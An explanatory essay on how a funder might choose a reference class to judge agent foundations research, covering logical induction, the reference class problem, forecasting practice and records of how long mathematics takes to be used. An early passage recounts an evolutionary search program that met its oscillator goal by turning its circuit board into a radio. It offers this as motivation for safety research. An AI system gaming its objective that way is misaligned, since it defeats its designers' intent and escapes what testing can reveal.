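# Choosing a reference class when funding agent foundations research

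## What is agent foundations, and why would a funder compare it with older research?

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and understand itself as part of the world. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them to pursue goals, whether a person, a company or a computer program. Researchers in the field hope their work will help make advanced artificial intelligence safe. They mostly use logic, probability theory and decision theory, and produce definitions, theorems and statements of open problems.

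The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the main agent foundations program from 2013 to 2024. MIRI published its research agenda in 2014 but added "Agent Foundations" to the title only in July 2016, to distinguish that agenda from a second one its staff planned to pursue in parallel, according to the update in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

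The case for agent foundations research starts from a doubt about how much testing can reveal. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an evolutionary search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick. A machine more intelligent than its designers could surprise them in worse ways, so Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of the problem such a machine is meant to solve and why a given design solves it.

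Soares and Fallenstein hope to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but anyone who writes a practical chess program needs the idea of it.

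### The four topics

The core of the agenda has four parts. One is induction, or learning from observation, by an agent that is part of the world it studies. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that watches a stream of ones and zeros, considers every computable process that could be producing them, and gives more weight to the simpler processes. This predictor stands outside the process it predicts, whereas a real machine is part of its world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that a complete model of the world would then have to include a complete model of the agent, as big as the agent itself. Researchers have not settled which worlds such an agent should consider possible, or what "simpler" means among them.

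Decision theory is the study of which available action is best. The standard puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two programs cannot affect each other but will make the same choice. A program that uses ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed while varying its own, so it chooses betrayal. A better method would account for the logical link between the two choices, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of that link. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen if the opponent runs the same method in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

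An agent may also have to reason about agents like itself, especially when it designs a more intelligent successor. It cannot predict everything the successor would do, since a successor it could fully predict would be no smarter. It therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor, and the obvious one is that the successor reasons in a similar way and that this way of reasoning is sound. This step fails in formal logic. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and trying to build in such self-trust leads to contradictions.

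The remaining topic is logical uncertainty. If a complicated machine drops a ball into one of two chutes, someone may know every lever in the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they know.

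### One problem and its solution

Someone who obeys the laws of probability cannot be uncertain whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, even if they have never computed it. Under one of these laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim that it is a 7 is a truth of arithmetic, which every statement implies, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same argument forces the claim's probability to zero.

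A sensible person who had to bet before computing the digit would give 7 a 10% chance. There are ten possible digits, about a tenth of the places computed so far are sevens, and nothing singles out this place. If somebody then proved that the digit was odd, the probability should rise to 20%, because 7 is one of five odd digits. Computing the digit would move the probability to 0 or 100%. All these changes come from thinking, without any new observation of the world.

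*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives this common-sense answer from a general rule. It treats an agent's probabilities as market prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% means anyone may buy or sell the share for 10 cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences and the agent posts new prices. Computer programs called traders then buy and sell shares. A trader counts as efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

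An agent meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader exploits the agent by making unlimited profits against the agent's probabilities while keeping its own losses within a fixed limit. The trader's profits and losses are calculated each day by valuing its holdings in every way consistent with the proofs so far.

The digits of pi illustrate the rule. Suppose the agent prices an endless series of claims that some digit is a 7, each about a digit so far out that it is computed long after the claim is priced. If the agent keeps pricing these claims at 5 cents, a trader can buy a share, wait for the digit to be computed, and buy again, never holding more than one unsettled share. About one share in ten pays a dollar, so the trader gains 5 cents a share on average, and the total gains have no limit. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader would profit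 by selling. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem proved that a computable procedure satisfies the criterion. This matters because it is easy to write down a standard that nothing can meet. They require traders to respond to prices without sudden jumps from buying to selling, so between a price at which a trader buys and a price at which it sells, there must be one at which it does neither. The procedure combines more and more traders into one large trader and posts prices at which that trader has no reason to trade.

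The paper also lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind, and the procedure has twelve of them. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to have only two: a computer can carry it out, and traders cannot exploit it in practice. The other ten follow, including trust in its own later beliefs and good calibration (about 80% of the claims it prices at 80% are true, provided that frequency settles down). Getting these ten properties without designing for them is considerable evidence that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning.

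It is much weaker evidence of practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and does not choose what to think about, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that how the algorithm revises its beliefs is not very transparent. They hope the work will be useful indirectly, as Solomonoff's theory was. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but statisticians and machine learning engineers commonly use its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalizing complexity.

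### Why a funder cannot judge the work directly

A funder who wants to know how much this theorem matters for AI safety could ask a logician to check that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Whether those definitions suit the AI systems that people will build is harder to judge, because that requires expertise in logic, decision theory and machine learning. Few people have all three, and some of those who do already work in the field and have a stake in the answer. The funder also can't give reviewers a clear test to apply. *Our research agenda*, from Dovetail, a small group working on agent foundations, states that its problems lack well-defined success criteria because finding definitions that people will come to accept is itself the problem.

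Experiments could replace expert opinion, but agent foundations researchers run hardly any. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes a researcher who spends the day reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and who has never needed an experiment. Altair argues that the powerful agents the theory concerns do not exist, and that building one to study it would be too dangerous. Altair also says that existing AI models do not show the behavior in question, but this claim dates from August 2025 and weakens as developers release more capable agents.

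One anonymous commenter on the essay finds this unacceptable, because humans and current AI models both behave like agents in some respects, and a theory of agents that applies to neither gives no reason for confidence about future machines. Altair replies that there is nothing to test yet, because after more than three years the work has not produced a theory that makes strong claims, and it may need a few more years. That is a fair description of early research, but it means that during those years no result could show a funder that the grant was failing. One small exception is a prediction by another commenter, Cole Wyeth, that language models would do reasonably well at approximating Solomonoff's ideal predictor without special training. Wyeth reports that they apparently do, but calls the connection very loose.

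The payoff also lies in the future. Soares and Fallenstein accept that no one can explain why a practical smarter-than-human system solves its problem until such systems exist. A correct and elegant theory might still not fit the machines that engineers build. If it did fit, its benefit might be a prevented accident, which is hard to credit to any particular grant.

### Estimating from similar cases

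People who cannot judge a plan on its details often look at how similar plans turned out. Suppose a homeowner has a quote of $100,000 for an extension and wonders whether the builder will keep to it. The homeowner could go through the drawings and add up materials and labor. This is an inside view, an estimate from the details of the case itself. To take an outside view, the homeowner would ignore the drawings and start from the record of similar cases, here the builder's earlier extensions. The past cases used for comparison are called the reference class.

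If the builder has taken on twenty extensions and kept twelve within budget, the base rate of success is 12 in 20, or 60%. The denominator is all twenty attempts, including the failures. A brochure showing eight of the extensions, seven of them within budget, would suggest a rate of nearly 90%, but the builder chose which jobs to include.

But the homeowner may have an old house. If five of the twenty jobs were on old houses, and the builder kept one of those within budget, the base rate falls to 20%. Both counts are correct. The five jobs resemble the new one more closely, but five is a small sample.

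The choice between the two classes changes how much the homeowner should set aside. Expected value is the total of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a job costs $100,000 on budget and $140,000 over budget, the expected cost is $116,000 at a success rate of 60% (0.6 × $100,000 + 0.4 × $140,000) and $132,000 at 20%.

The 10% answer for the digit of pi was also an outside view, since it was based on how often similar claims are true. It caused no such trouble because, as far as anyone can tell, the digits are what Garrabrant and colleagues call pseudorandom. This means that the share of true claims settles at 10% in whichever part of the series an efficient method picks out, so every reference class a reasoner could practically choose gives the same answer. Research programs are more like houses, and their success rates depend heavily on which ones the funder counts.

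Past theoretical programs are also harder to count than houses, because nobody keeps a full list of them and people disagree about what success would have been. The rare successes may be worth far more than all the failures cost, which is why aysja, a commenter on Altair's essay, objects to ruling out an approach on its base rate alone. Much of that discussion is in effect a dispute over reference classes. Altair likens agent foundations to the early theory of computation and points out that people invented fully general programming languages before they built computers to run them. Nate Showell prefers the comparison with string theory, a branch of physics that deals with energies beyond the reach of experiments. Mateusz Bagiński thinks the field might resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe and simulate the rest.

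A funder has three main reference classes to choose from. Day-to-day work in agent foundations most resembles pure mathematics, most of which mathematicians pursue with no application in mind. Cryptography, along with other theory that researchers developed before it was used, has a similar purpose to agent foundations, since cryptographers also try to define safety exactly and prove that a design has it. Earlier formal theories of AI, such as Solomonoff's, are closest in subject because they are also attempts to define ideal reasoning. A funder who thinks of cryptography will expect practical use far more readily than one who thinks of pure mathematics. One who thinks of Solomonoff's theory may expect engineers to borrow an idea without implementing the theory itself.

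## What makes a past research program a fair comparison?

Agent foundations belongs to all three of these reference classes and to many others, such as theoretical research in general, projects that philanthropists fund, and fields with fewer than a hundred researchers. Each class has its own success rate, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866. Everything has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the rate of an outcome varies from one class to the next. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people in the audience paid for admission. The audience includes 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person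 in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole audience, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the scouts.

These exact counts happen to imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If a few more people had paid, the counts would not have settled whether Alfred did, and there is no general rule for choosing among the three rates.

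Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects every major account of probability. Some philosophers saw it as a problem only for people who define a probability as the share of cases in a class. But someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to hold one degree of belief about Alfred rather than another, and the only reasons available are the conflicting rates.

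The problem shrinks for someone who makes many predictions and sees how they turn out. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will soon return, and one gives a large group of patients much higher odds than the other. The hospital can treat that group as a new reference class and count how many came back. At least one model must be wrong about the group on average, and the hospital can use the count to correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that this method works for large populations but not for a single case. A science agency with thousands of finished grants could try it, but a funder of agent foundations has only a few grants to learn from.

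### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A life insurer who follows this advice compares a customer with people of the same age, sex and state of health, but stops adding details before the group becomes too small to give reliable statistics.

A funder of agent foundations quickly runs out of similar past programs. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a hydroelectric dam in Canada, gives 20 to 30 similar projects as the usual minimum for a forecast from past cases. It is hard to name even five members of a closely matching class, such as "mathematical theories that researchers developed to make a technology safe before anyone had built it". Classes with 20 members, such as "new branches of mathematics", leave out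 some important feature of agent foundations.

Reichenbach's advice also assumes that one class is the narrowest. The scouts are a narrower class than the whole audience, but the scouts and the Canadians overlap without either class containing the other. Pure mathematics, cryptography and earlier formal theories of AI overlap in the same way. A funder who followed the advice would use only the cases that belong to all three, and there are hardly any.

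### How forecasters choose a class

Psychologists and planners have worked on a more practical version of the problem. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls putting together a team in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After a year, the members estimated that they needed about two more years to finish a draft. Kahneman then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this but had not connected it with the team's forecast. The team carried on, and the book was completed eight years later.

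Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers generally treat their problems as unique and neglect past statistics. Kahneman admits that the accuracy of Fox's figures was "surely a fluke", and adds that the general argument for the outside view holds only if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he tells planners to pick a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project in it. The class should be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. This is the same advice Reichenbach gave, and it is no easier to follow here.

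The procedure works in construction partly because a mediocre choice of class does little harm. Flyvbjerg reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Someone planning a railway tunnel could argue for either of the first two figures, but both are much better than assuming no overrun. Candidate classes for a research program can differ much more. Flyvbjerg also concedes that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies with few precedents.

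Researchers who call their work unprecedented should still be careful. For *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 computing projects to rate from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger. Fifty-nine managers gave a seven or higher, and in every case the same organization or industry had already carried out a similar project. Some of those precedents were very close. For example, the banks whose managers called a regulatory project unique had done similar ones before. No earlier research program matches agent foundations that closely, so the study supports looking for partial precedents more than it supports trusting any single one.

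Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest using partial precedents by breaking a project into parts and finding a reference class for each. For agent foundations, the parts might be whether researchers will prove interesting theorems, whether other people will accept their definitions, and whether engineers will use the results. Pure mathematics has a long record on whether researchers prove interesting theorems, but a much thinner one on whether engineers use the results.

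The other way is to use a class as a bound. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of closing the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. The official used Flyvbjerg's data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, assuming that closing nuclear plants would carry greater cost risks. A funder who believes that agent foundations is harder than cryptography in every relevant way could likewise use cryptography's success rate as a maximum.

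### Reference class tennis

People can also choose a class because it supports what they already think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, complained in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that forecasters tend to pick their analogies after deciding what the result should be. He later named the practice "reference class tennis" and described an example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

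The argument was about whether self-improving AI would transform the world. A commenter called taw classed this idea with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said that none of them had come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with four great accelerations in the history of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the moment when human design began to replace evolution, which suggest that people who expect gradual change will be badly wrong. Whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say in hindsight that their class was the obvious choice.

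Yudkowsky accepts forecasts from past cases when the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. For example, students who planned to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and they will probably do the same with their next essay. When the cases differ more, Yudkowsky would list the past events without their labels and ask how much each one reveals about the new case. Hanson replied that inside and outside views differ only by degree, and that people should check how reliable their categories have been. A funder can follow both pieces of advice, and it also helps to choose the reference class before looking up its success rate.

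Reference classes can still be useful when there are many to choose from. Forecasters in the political scientist Philip Tetlock's tournaments had many possible classes for any political event, and the best of them still predicted well. But the forecasters usually learned within a year whether they had been right, and funders of theoretical research don't find out that quickly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the term "outside view" misleads people. Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists eight things people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird. Kokotajlo guesses that only 20% of uses involve a reference class, and worries that the shared name gives the other methods an undeserved reputation. One reviewer objected that people misuse many good terms and that asking a speaker to be more specific would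 be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by the proposal to taboo the term.

Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on a small sample and weaker similarities. By this standard, "agent foundations is like cryptography" is an analogy, because cryptography is one field. A list of 30 attempts by cryptographers to define a kind of security, with the result of each, would be a reference class.

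### What to settle before counting

To make such a list, a funder has to choose a unit to count, a standard of success, a denominator and a time window.

A past program's success rate depends on whether the unit counted is a theorem, an institute or a whole field. A hypothetical field has four institutes that have each proved 50 theorems. Engineers use two of the 200 theorems, and both came from the same institute. The same history gives a success rate of 1% for theorems, 25% for institutes and 100% for the field.

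Suppose a grant would pay for another 50 theorems. If each had an independent 1% chance of being useful, the chance of at least one useful theorem would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Counting institutes gives 25%, because both successes came from the same institute. Research successes often cluster like this, so a funder should usually count units roughly the size of the grant. The 100% figure is the least helpful, since the field might have succeeded without this grant.

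The success rate of Fox's textbook teams also depends on when a funder counts and what counts as success. None of the teams finished in less than seven years, so the rate would have been zero after five years and 60% after ten. Kahneman's team finished its textbook, but the ministry lost interest and nobody used it, so the project failed if success means that schools use the book.

Fox got the denominator by remembering teams that gave up. Someone who looked only at published textbooks would have concluded that every team finishes. Theoretical research has the same problem. In the comments on Altair's essay, aysja defends reasoning without experiments by listing successes such as Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing's account of computation, but doesn't say how many similar attempts failed.

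### Where agent foundations stands

The main candidate classes differ on five features that plausibly affect whether and how soon theoretical work succeeds. The entries below describe typical work, and each class has exceptions.

| Feature | Pure mathematics | Cryptography and other theory built ahead of use | Earlier formal theories of AI | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical aim | Usually none | Usually yes | Sometimes | Yes, safer AI |
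| Agreed definition of success | Yes for a proof, no for its importance | Often, once researchers define the attack or task | Partly | Not yet |
| Feedback from tests | Other mathematicians check proofs | Proof checking, and attacks or trials once someone builds the system | Some, when programmers build a version | Proof checking and hardly any experiments |
| Object exists yet | Does not apply | Sometimes | Only in weak forms | Disputed |
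| Deadline | None | Sometimes | Usually none | Yes, but nobody knows the date |

Agent foundations has a practical aim, unlike most pure mathematics, but past research can be hard to classify by its aim. Altair, who admits to not being very confident, says Alan Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, correctly point out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics from David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical method of deciding which statements follow from given axioms. The theory of computation, perhaps the most encouraging precedent for agent foundations, is therefore a success for pure mathematics more than for research with a practical goal.

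Agent foundations also has no agreed definition of success, which sets it apart even from pure mathematics, where a researcher can state a conjecture before trying to prove it. Altair expects a good theory of agents to apply whatever the agents are made of, but does not yet know which mathematical objects would represent them.

Whether agent foundations studies something that already exists depends on what its theory is about. Altair considers it unusual in science to study a phenomenon that has not happened yet. The anonymous critic of the essay disagrees, because scientists also search for room-temperature superconductors, which nobody has made. That comparison is only partly fair, since those scientists can make candidate materials and measure them. Elsewhere in the discussion, Altair describes the goal as a general theory of agency that would make testable predictions about current and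 near-future systems. With such a theory, agent foundations would have an existing object to study and much better feedback.

The deadline restricts how a funder can use the other reference classes. A theorem in pure mathematics can count as a success even if nobody applies it for a century, but agent foundations has to produce something useful before developers build the agents it is meant to make safe. A past success that went unused for 60 years should therefore count as a failure here, unless the funder expects dangerous AI to be at least that far away.

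### Does intelligence have simple laws?

People often disagree about these comparisons because they disagree about intelligence itself. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named one side "realism about rationality" in September 2018. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, realists think reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness in biology. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact results about it. Fitness, roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces, is just as important to biologists, but it depends on the whole organism and its environment, and nobody can reduce it to a short equation.

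Realists can reasonably compare agent foundations with mechanics or the theory of computation, where a few definitions supported a large body of results. Skeptics would compare it with attempts to write exact laws for living things or societies. A funder therefore has to decide between these views to choose a reference class.

Under Altair's essay, the anonymous critic quotes a commenter called Villiam, who defended realism with a story about the planets. One group of astronomers insists that planets follow a simple rule and guesses that they move in circles. Another insists that nature is too complicated for simple rules. The circles are wrong, but the people who eventually find the right orbits are successors of the first group, because the second has no reason to keep looking.

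Ngo replied that the story depends on the example. Planetary motion is fairly easy to put into equations, and astronomers could not experiment on the planets. Sociologists who study happiness, or investors who want to know which startups succeed, can make progress by trying things. Colleagues who insisted on finding a simple law might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

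The critic adds that computation may have been unusually easy to formalize. People have tried to find exact definitions for many intuitive ideas, and the successes are not a fair sample. This is a good reason not to assume that agency will turn out like computation, though it doesn't show that agency will be hard to formalize. Logical induction is some evidence for the realists, since it has many desirable properties that Garrabrant and colleagues did not aim for. But it concerns only belief, and it doesn't show how closely real minds or trained AI models resemble the ideal.

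Others reject the choice between a simple theory and no theory. The commenter Kaarel considers the study of thinking a broad field that already includes Noam Chomsky's work on syntax, Kurt Gödel's on logic and Charles Darwin's on evolution, and expects it to keep growing without ever reaching a final theory. If Kaarel is right, a funder should count useful contributions rather than completed theories. The success rate would then probably be higher, but each success would be smaller.

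The wiki page notes that even the subject of the dispute is unsettled. Some defenders of MIRI's research deny that its value depends on realism. A narrower disagreement is about how much we can learn about the machines people will actually build by studying the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. Shannon's tree of chess moves was a helpful limiting case, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a theory of agents may not be able to assume either.

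Ngo has since changed position, and in a 2025 comment on Altair's essay endorses something very close to realism about rationality and wants researchers to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI safety. One researcher's change of mind is weak evidence, and Altair now counts Ngo among the people doing agent foundations. But the new position would change which comparisons are fair. Researchers could check their theories against companies and governments, which already exist. The record of mathematical theories in economics and sociology, including the ones that failed, would also be relevant to agent foundations.

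## What does the record of pure mathematics predict?

Of the reference classes, pure mathematics is closest to agent foundations in its daily work. It has produced some of the best-known examples of theories that became useful long after their invention.

In 1854 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann gave a lecture on curved spaces with any number of dimensions. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita later worked out how to calculate with such spaces. In 1907 Albert Einstein realized that nobody can distinguish the effects of uniform gravity from those of acceleration, which led to the idea that gravity is a curvature of space and time. To put this idea into equations, he turned in 1912 to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, and to the geometry Riemann had started. Einstein published the general theory of relativity in 1915, 61 years after Riemann's lecture.

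Quaternions took longer to find a use. An ordinary complex number has two parts, and in 1843 William Rowan Hamilton found a consistent way to calculate with numbers that have four. Hamilton spent the rest of his life promoting them, but Lord Kelvin saw little value in them, and by 1900 physicists had switched to vectors. Mathematicians came to regard quaternions as beautiful and impractical. About 150 years after Hamilton's discovery, programmers found them very good for rotating objects in three dimensions, and computer games and robots now depend on them.

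Both stories appear in *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011), which presents seven cases of theory that later found a use. The mathematician Peter Rowlett had asked members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for little-known examples.

| Mathematics | Date | Later use | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing of spheres | 1611 | Modems, 1970s | 360 years |
| Law of large numbers | 1713 | Insurance, 18th century | Under 90 years |
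| Topology | 1735 | DNA, brain scans and phone networks, 1990s | 255 years |
| Quaternions | 1843 | Computer graphics and robotics | 150 years |
| Riemann's geometry | 1854 | General relativity, 1915 | 61 years |
| Hilbert space | 1900s | Quantum mechanics, 1920s | 20 years |
| Parrondo's paradox | 1996 | Still under study in 2011 | None yet |

### What the stories leave out

Rowlett asked for successes, so people had no reason to send in unused theories, and the list cannot give a success rate. Rowlett also left out famous successes, such as the use of number theory in cryptography. The stories do support Rowlett's argument that nobody can tell in advance which mathematics will find an application.

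Unused theories are easy to find if you look. The mathematician Keith Devlin worked for years on the theory of infinite sets, and he reports that the content of that work has not found an application but the way of thinking has. It led to research on intelligence analysis that the National Security Agency, the US Navy and the US Army funded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A funder counting theorems that found a use would record Devlin's set theory work as a failure, though it might count as a success for a funder counting trained people.

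Several of the mathematicians on Rowlett's list also had a use in mind, so these stories are weaker support for undirected work than they first appear. Riemann foresaw that curved spaces might describe the physical world, and Hamilton expected quaternions to help with mechanics and optics. Probability theory came from gamblers who wanted to know their odds. Hilbert space grew out of attempts to make Joseph Fourier's work on heat rigorous. Topology is the clearest case of mathematicians working for a very long time with no expectation of use, and it has one of the longest lags.

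Even a complete list of theories would give different success rates depending on the year of the count. Someone who reviewed the mathematics of the 1840s in 1900 would have put quaternions among the failures. Some theories that look useless today will also find uses later, so a count made now underestimates what mathematics eventually contributes. The count may still be about right for a funder who needs results soon.

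### From papers to patents

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, of the Kellogg School of Management, started from a list of nearly everything scientists had published, rather than from hand-picked stories. They traced the citations among 32 million journal articles from 1945 to 2013 and nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017). A paper that a patent cites has a distance of 1. If no patent cites a paper but a distance-1 paper does, its distance is 2, and so on.

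Eighty percent of the papers with at least one citation were connected to a later patent by a chain of citations. Patents appeared an average of about six years after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links usually formed within 20 years. Jones concluded that the benefits of discoveries arrive "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future".

An 80% success rate would make almost any research grant look good, but a chain of citations is a weak form of use. Suppose each paper is cited by ten later papers, with no overlap, and patents directly cite only one paper in a thousand. Following the citations for three steps leads to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 papers. The chance that a patent cites at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹¹¹⁰, or 67%, and after a fourth step it is above 99.99%. Real citations overlap a lot, so the true figures are lower, but long chains will connect many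 papers to patents even if the inventors learned nothing from those papers. Scientists also cite work out of courtesy, or to disagree with it.

The 80% figure leaves out papers that nobody cited, and it covers all the sciences together. Mathematics papers were the least likely of any field's to be cited directly by a patent, although many had indirect links. Computer science patents, however, were among the most likely to cite research. Agent foundations belongs partly to both fields, so a funder could defend either comparison.

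Patents are also a poor record of how people use mathematics. US law does not allow a patent on an abstract mathematical idea, and an engineer can apply a theorem without patenting or citing anything. If an AI company changed how it trains its models because of a theorem about agents, that use might not appear in any patent. The citation data for mathematics can therefore miss uses that mattered, as well as count links that made no difference.

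The short lags also need careful reading, because the data cover only papers from 1945 onward and patents up to 2015. No lag longer than 70 years could appear, and quaternions would not have qualified. Anecdotes are biased toward long lags, since a theory that waited 150 years makes a better story than one that waited six. The typical lag for mathematics that does find a use is probably between those in the data and those in the anecdotes, and closer to decades than to centuries.

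### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Conjectures are much easier to count than uses of pure mathematics, because they have dates and everyone agrees when one is settled.

AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, listed the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the data fit a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after someone poses them. The group's statistical method also includes unsolved conjectures. For example, one posed in 1980 and still open in 2020 counts as having lasted at least 40 years. Leaving out the unsolved conjectures would make it look as if mathematicians solve conjectures much faster than they do.

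In a 2010 *New Scientist* article, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, revisited the estimate using 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 were settled and 84 were open. The simplest model that fitted the data was a constant 1% chance of a solution each year, or an average wait of 100 years.

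A funder can turn either result into a forecast. At 1% a year, a conjecture has a 9.5% chance of being solved within a decade. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance is about 6%. The two estimates come from much the same list, so their rough agreement doesn't make either more reliable.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at 41%. A constant 1% chance per year gives the same figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. With a constant rate, the years already passed don't affect the chance of a solution later, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only 11%. Nobody solved it in that time. Someone funding work on an old problem should count only the years ahead.

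Wikipedia's list is a sample of memorable conjectures. Mathematicians answer many questions within a few years, and these rarely become famous enough to have an entry. Hisano and Sornette found signs that many quickly solved conjectures were missing, and the fit improved when they dropped every waiting time under 20 years. This omission makes mathematics look slower than it is. Bergal points to a bias in the other direction, because people may forget old conjectures that nobody ever solved. The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously, so a rate based on earlier centuries may not apply to this one. Hisano and Sornette conclude that there is too little data, and too much change over time, for a meaningful answer. AI has since added to the change. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that models were solving long-open problems, so these figures probably underestimate how quickly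 conjectures posed today will be solved.

Proving a result is also different from using it, and the use can come first. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the tightest way to pack spheres, and in 1998 Thomas Hales proved it. But in the 1970s the engineer Gordon Lang had already used the mathematics of sphere packing to build a modem, treating each signal as a sphere with room for noise around it. Lang needed a good packing more than a proof of which one was best. An AI developer might borrow a definition from agent foundations long before anyone proves the theorems around it, or might ignore the theorems after someone has proved them.

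Agent foundations researchers are also still working out what their questions are. Neither study counts the time it takes to turn a vague idea into an exact statement, because both start measuring when somebody writes the conjecture down.

### A forward count from medicine

Medical researchers have tracked a set of promising ideas to see whether they came into use, which would be hard to do for mathematics. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six leading science journals for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

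Researchers had tested 27 of the 101 findings in at least one published randomized trial, and 19 had at least one favorable trial. Five were in licensed use, and doctors used only one of them widely. The success rate is 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on which of these counts as success. The 1% rests on a single case, so the true rate could easily be 0.1% or as high as 5%.

The researchers in this study chose findings by what the articles promised, before looking at what happened to them. They stated several standards of success and waited about 20 years. The stories about mathematics lack these features. The researchers also found that a finding with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. In mathematics, by contrast, a proved theorem stays proved and can still be used long afterward.

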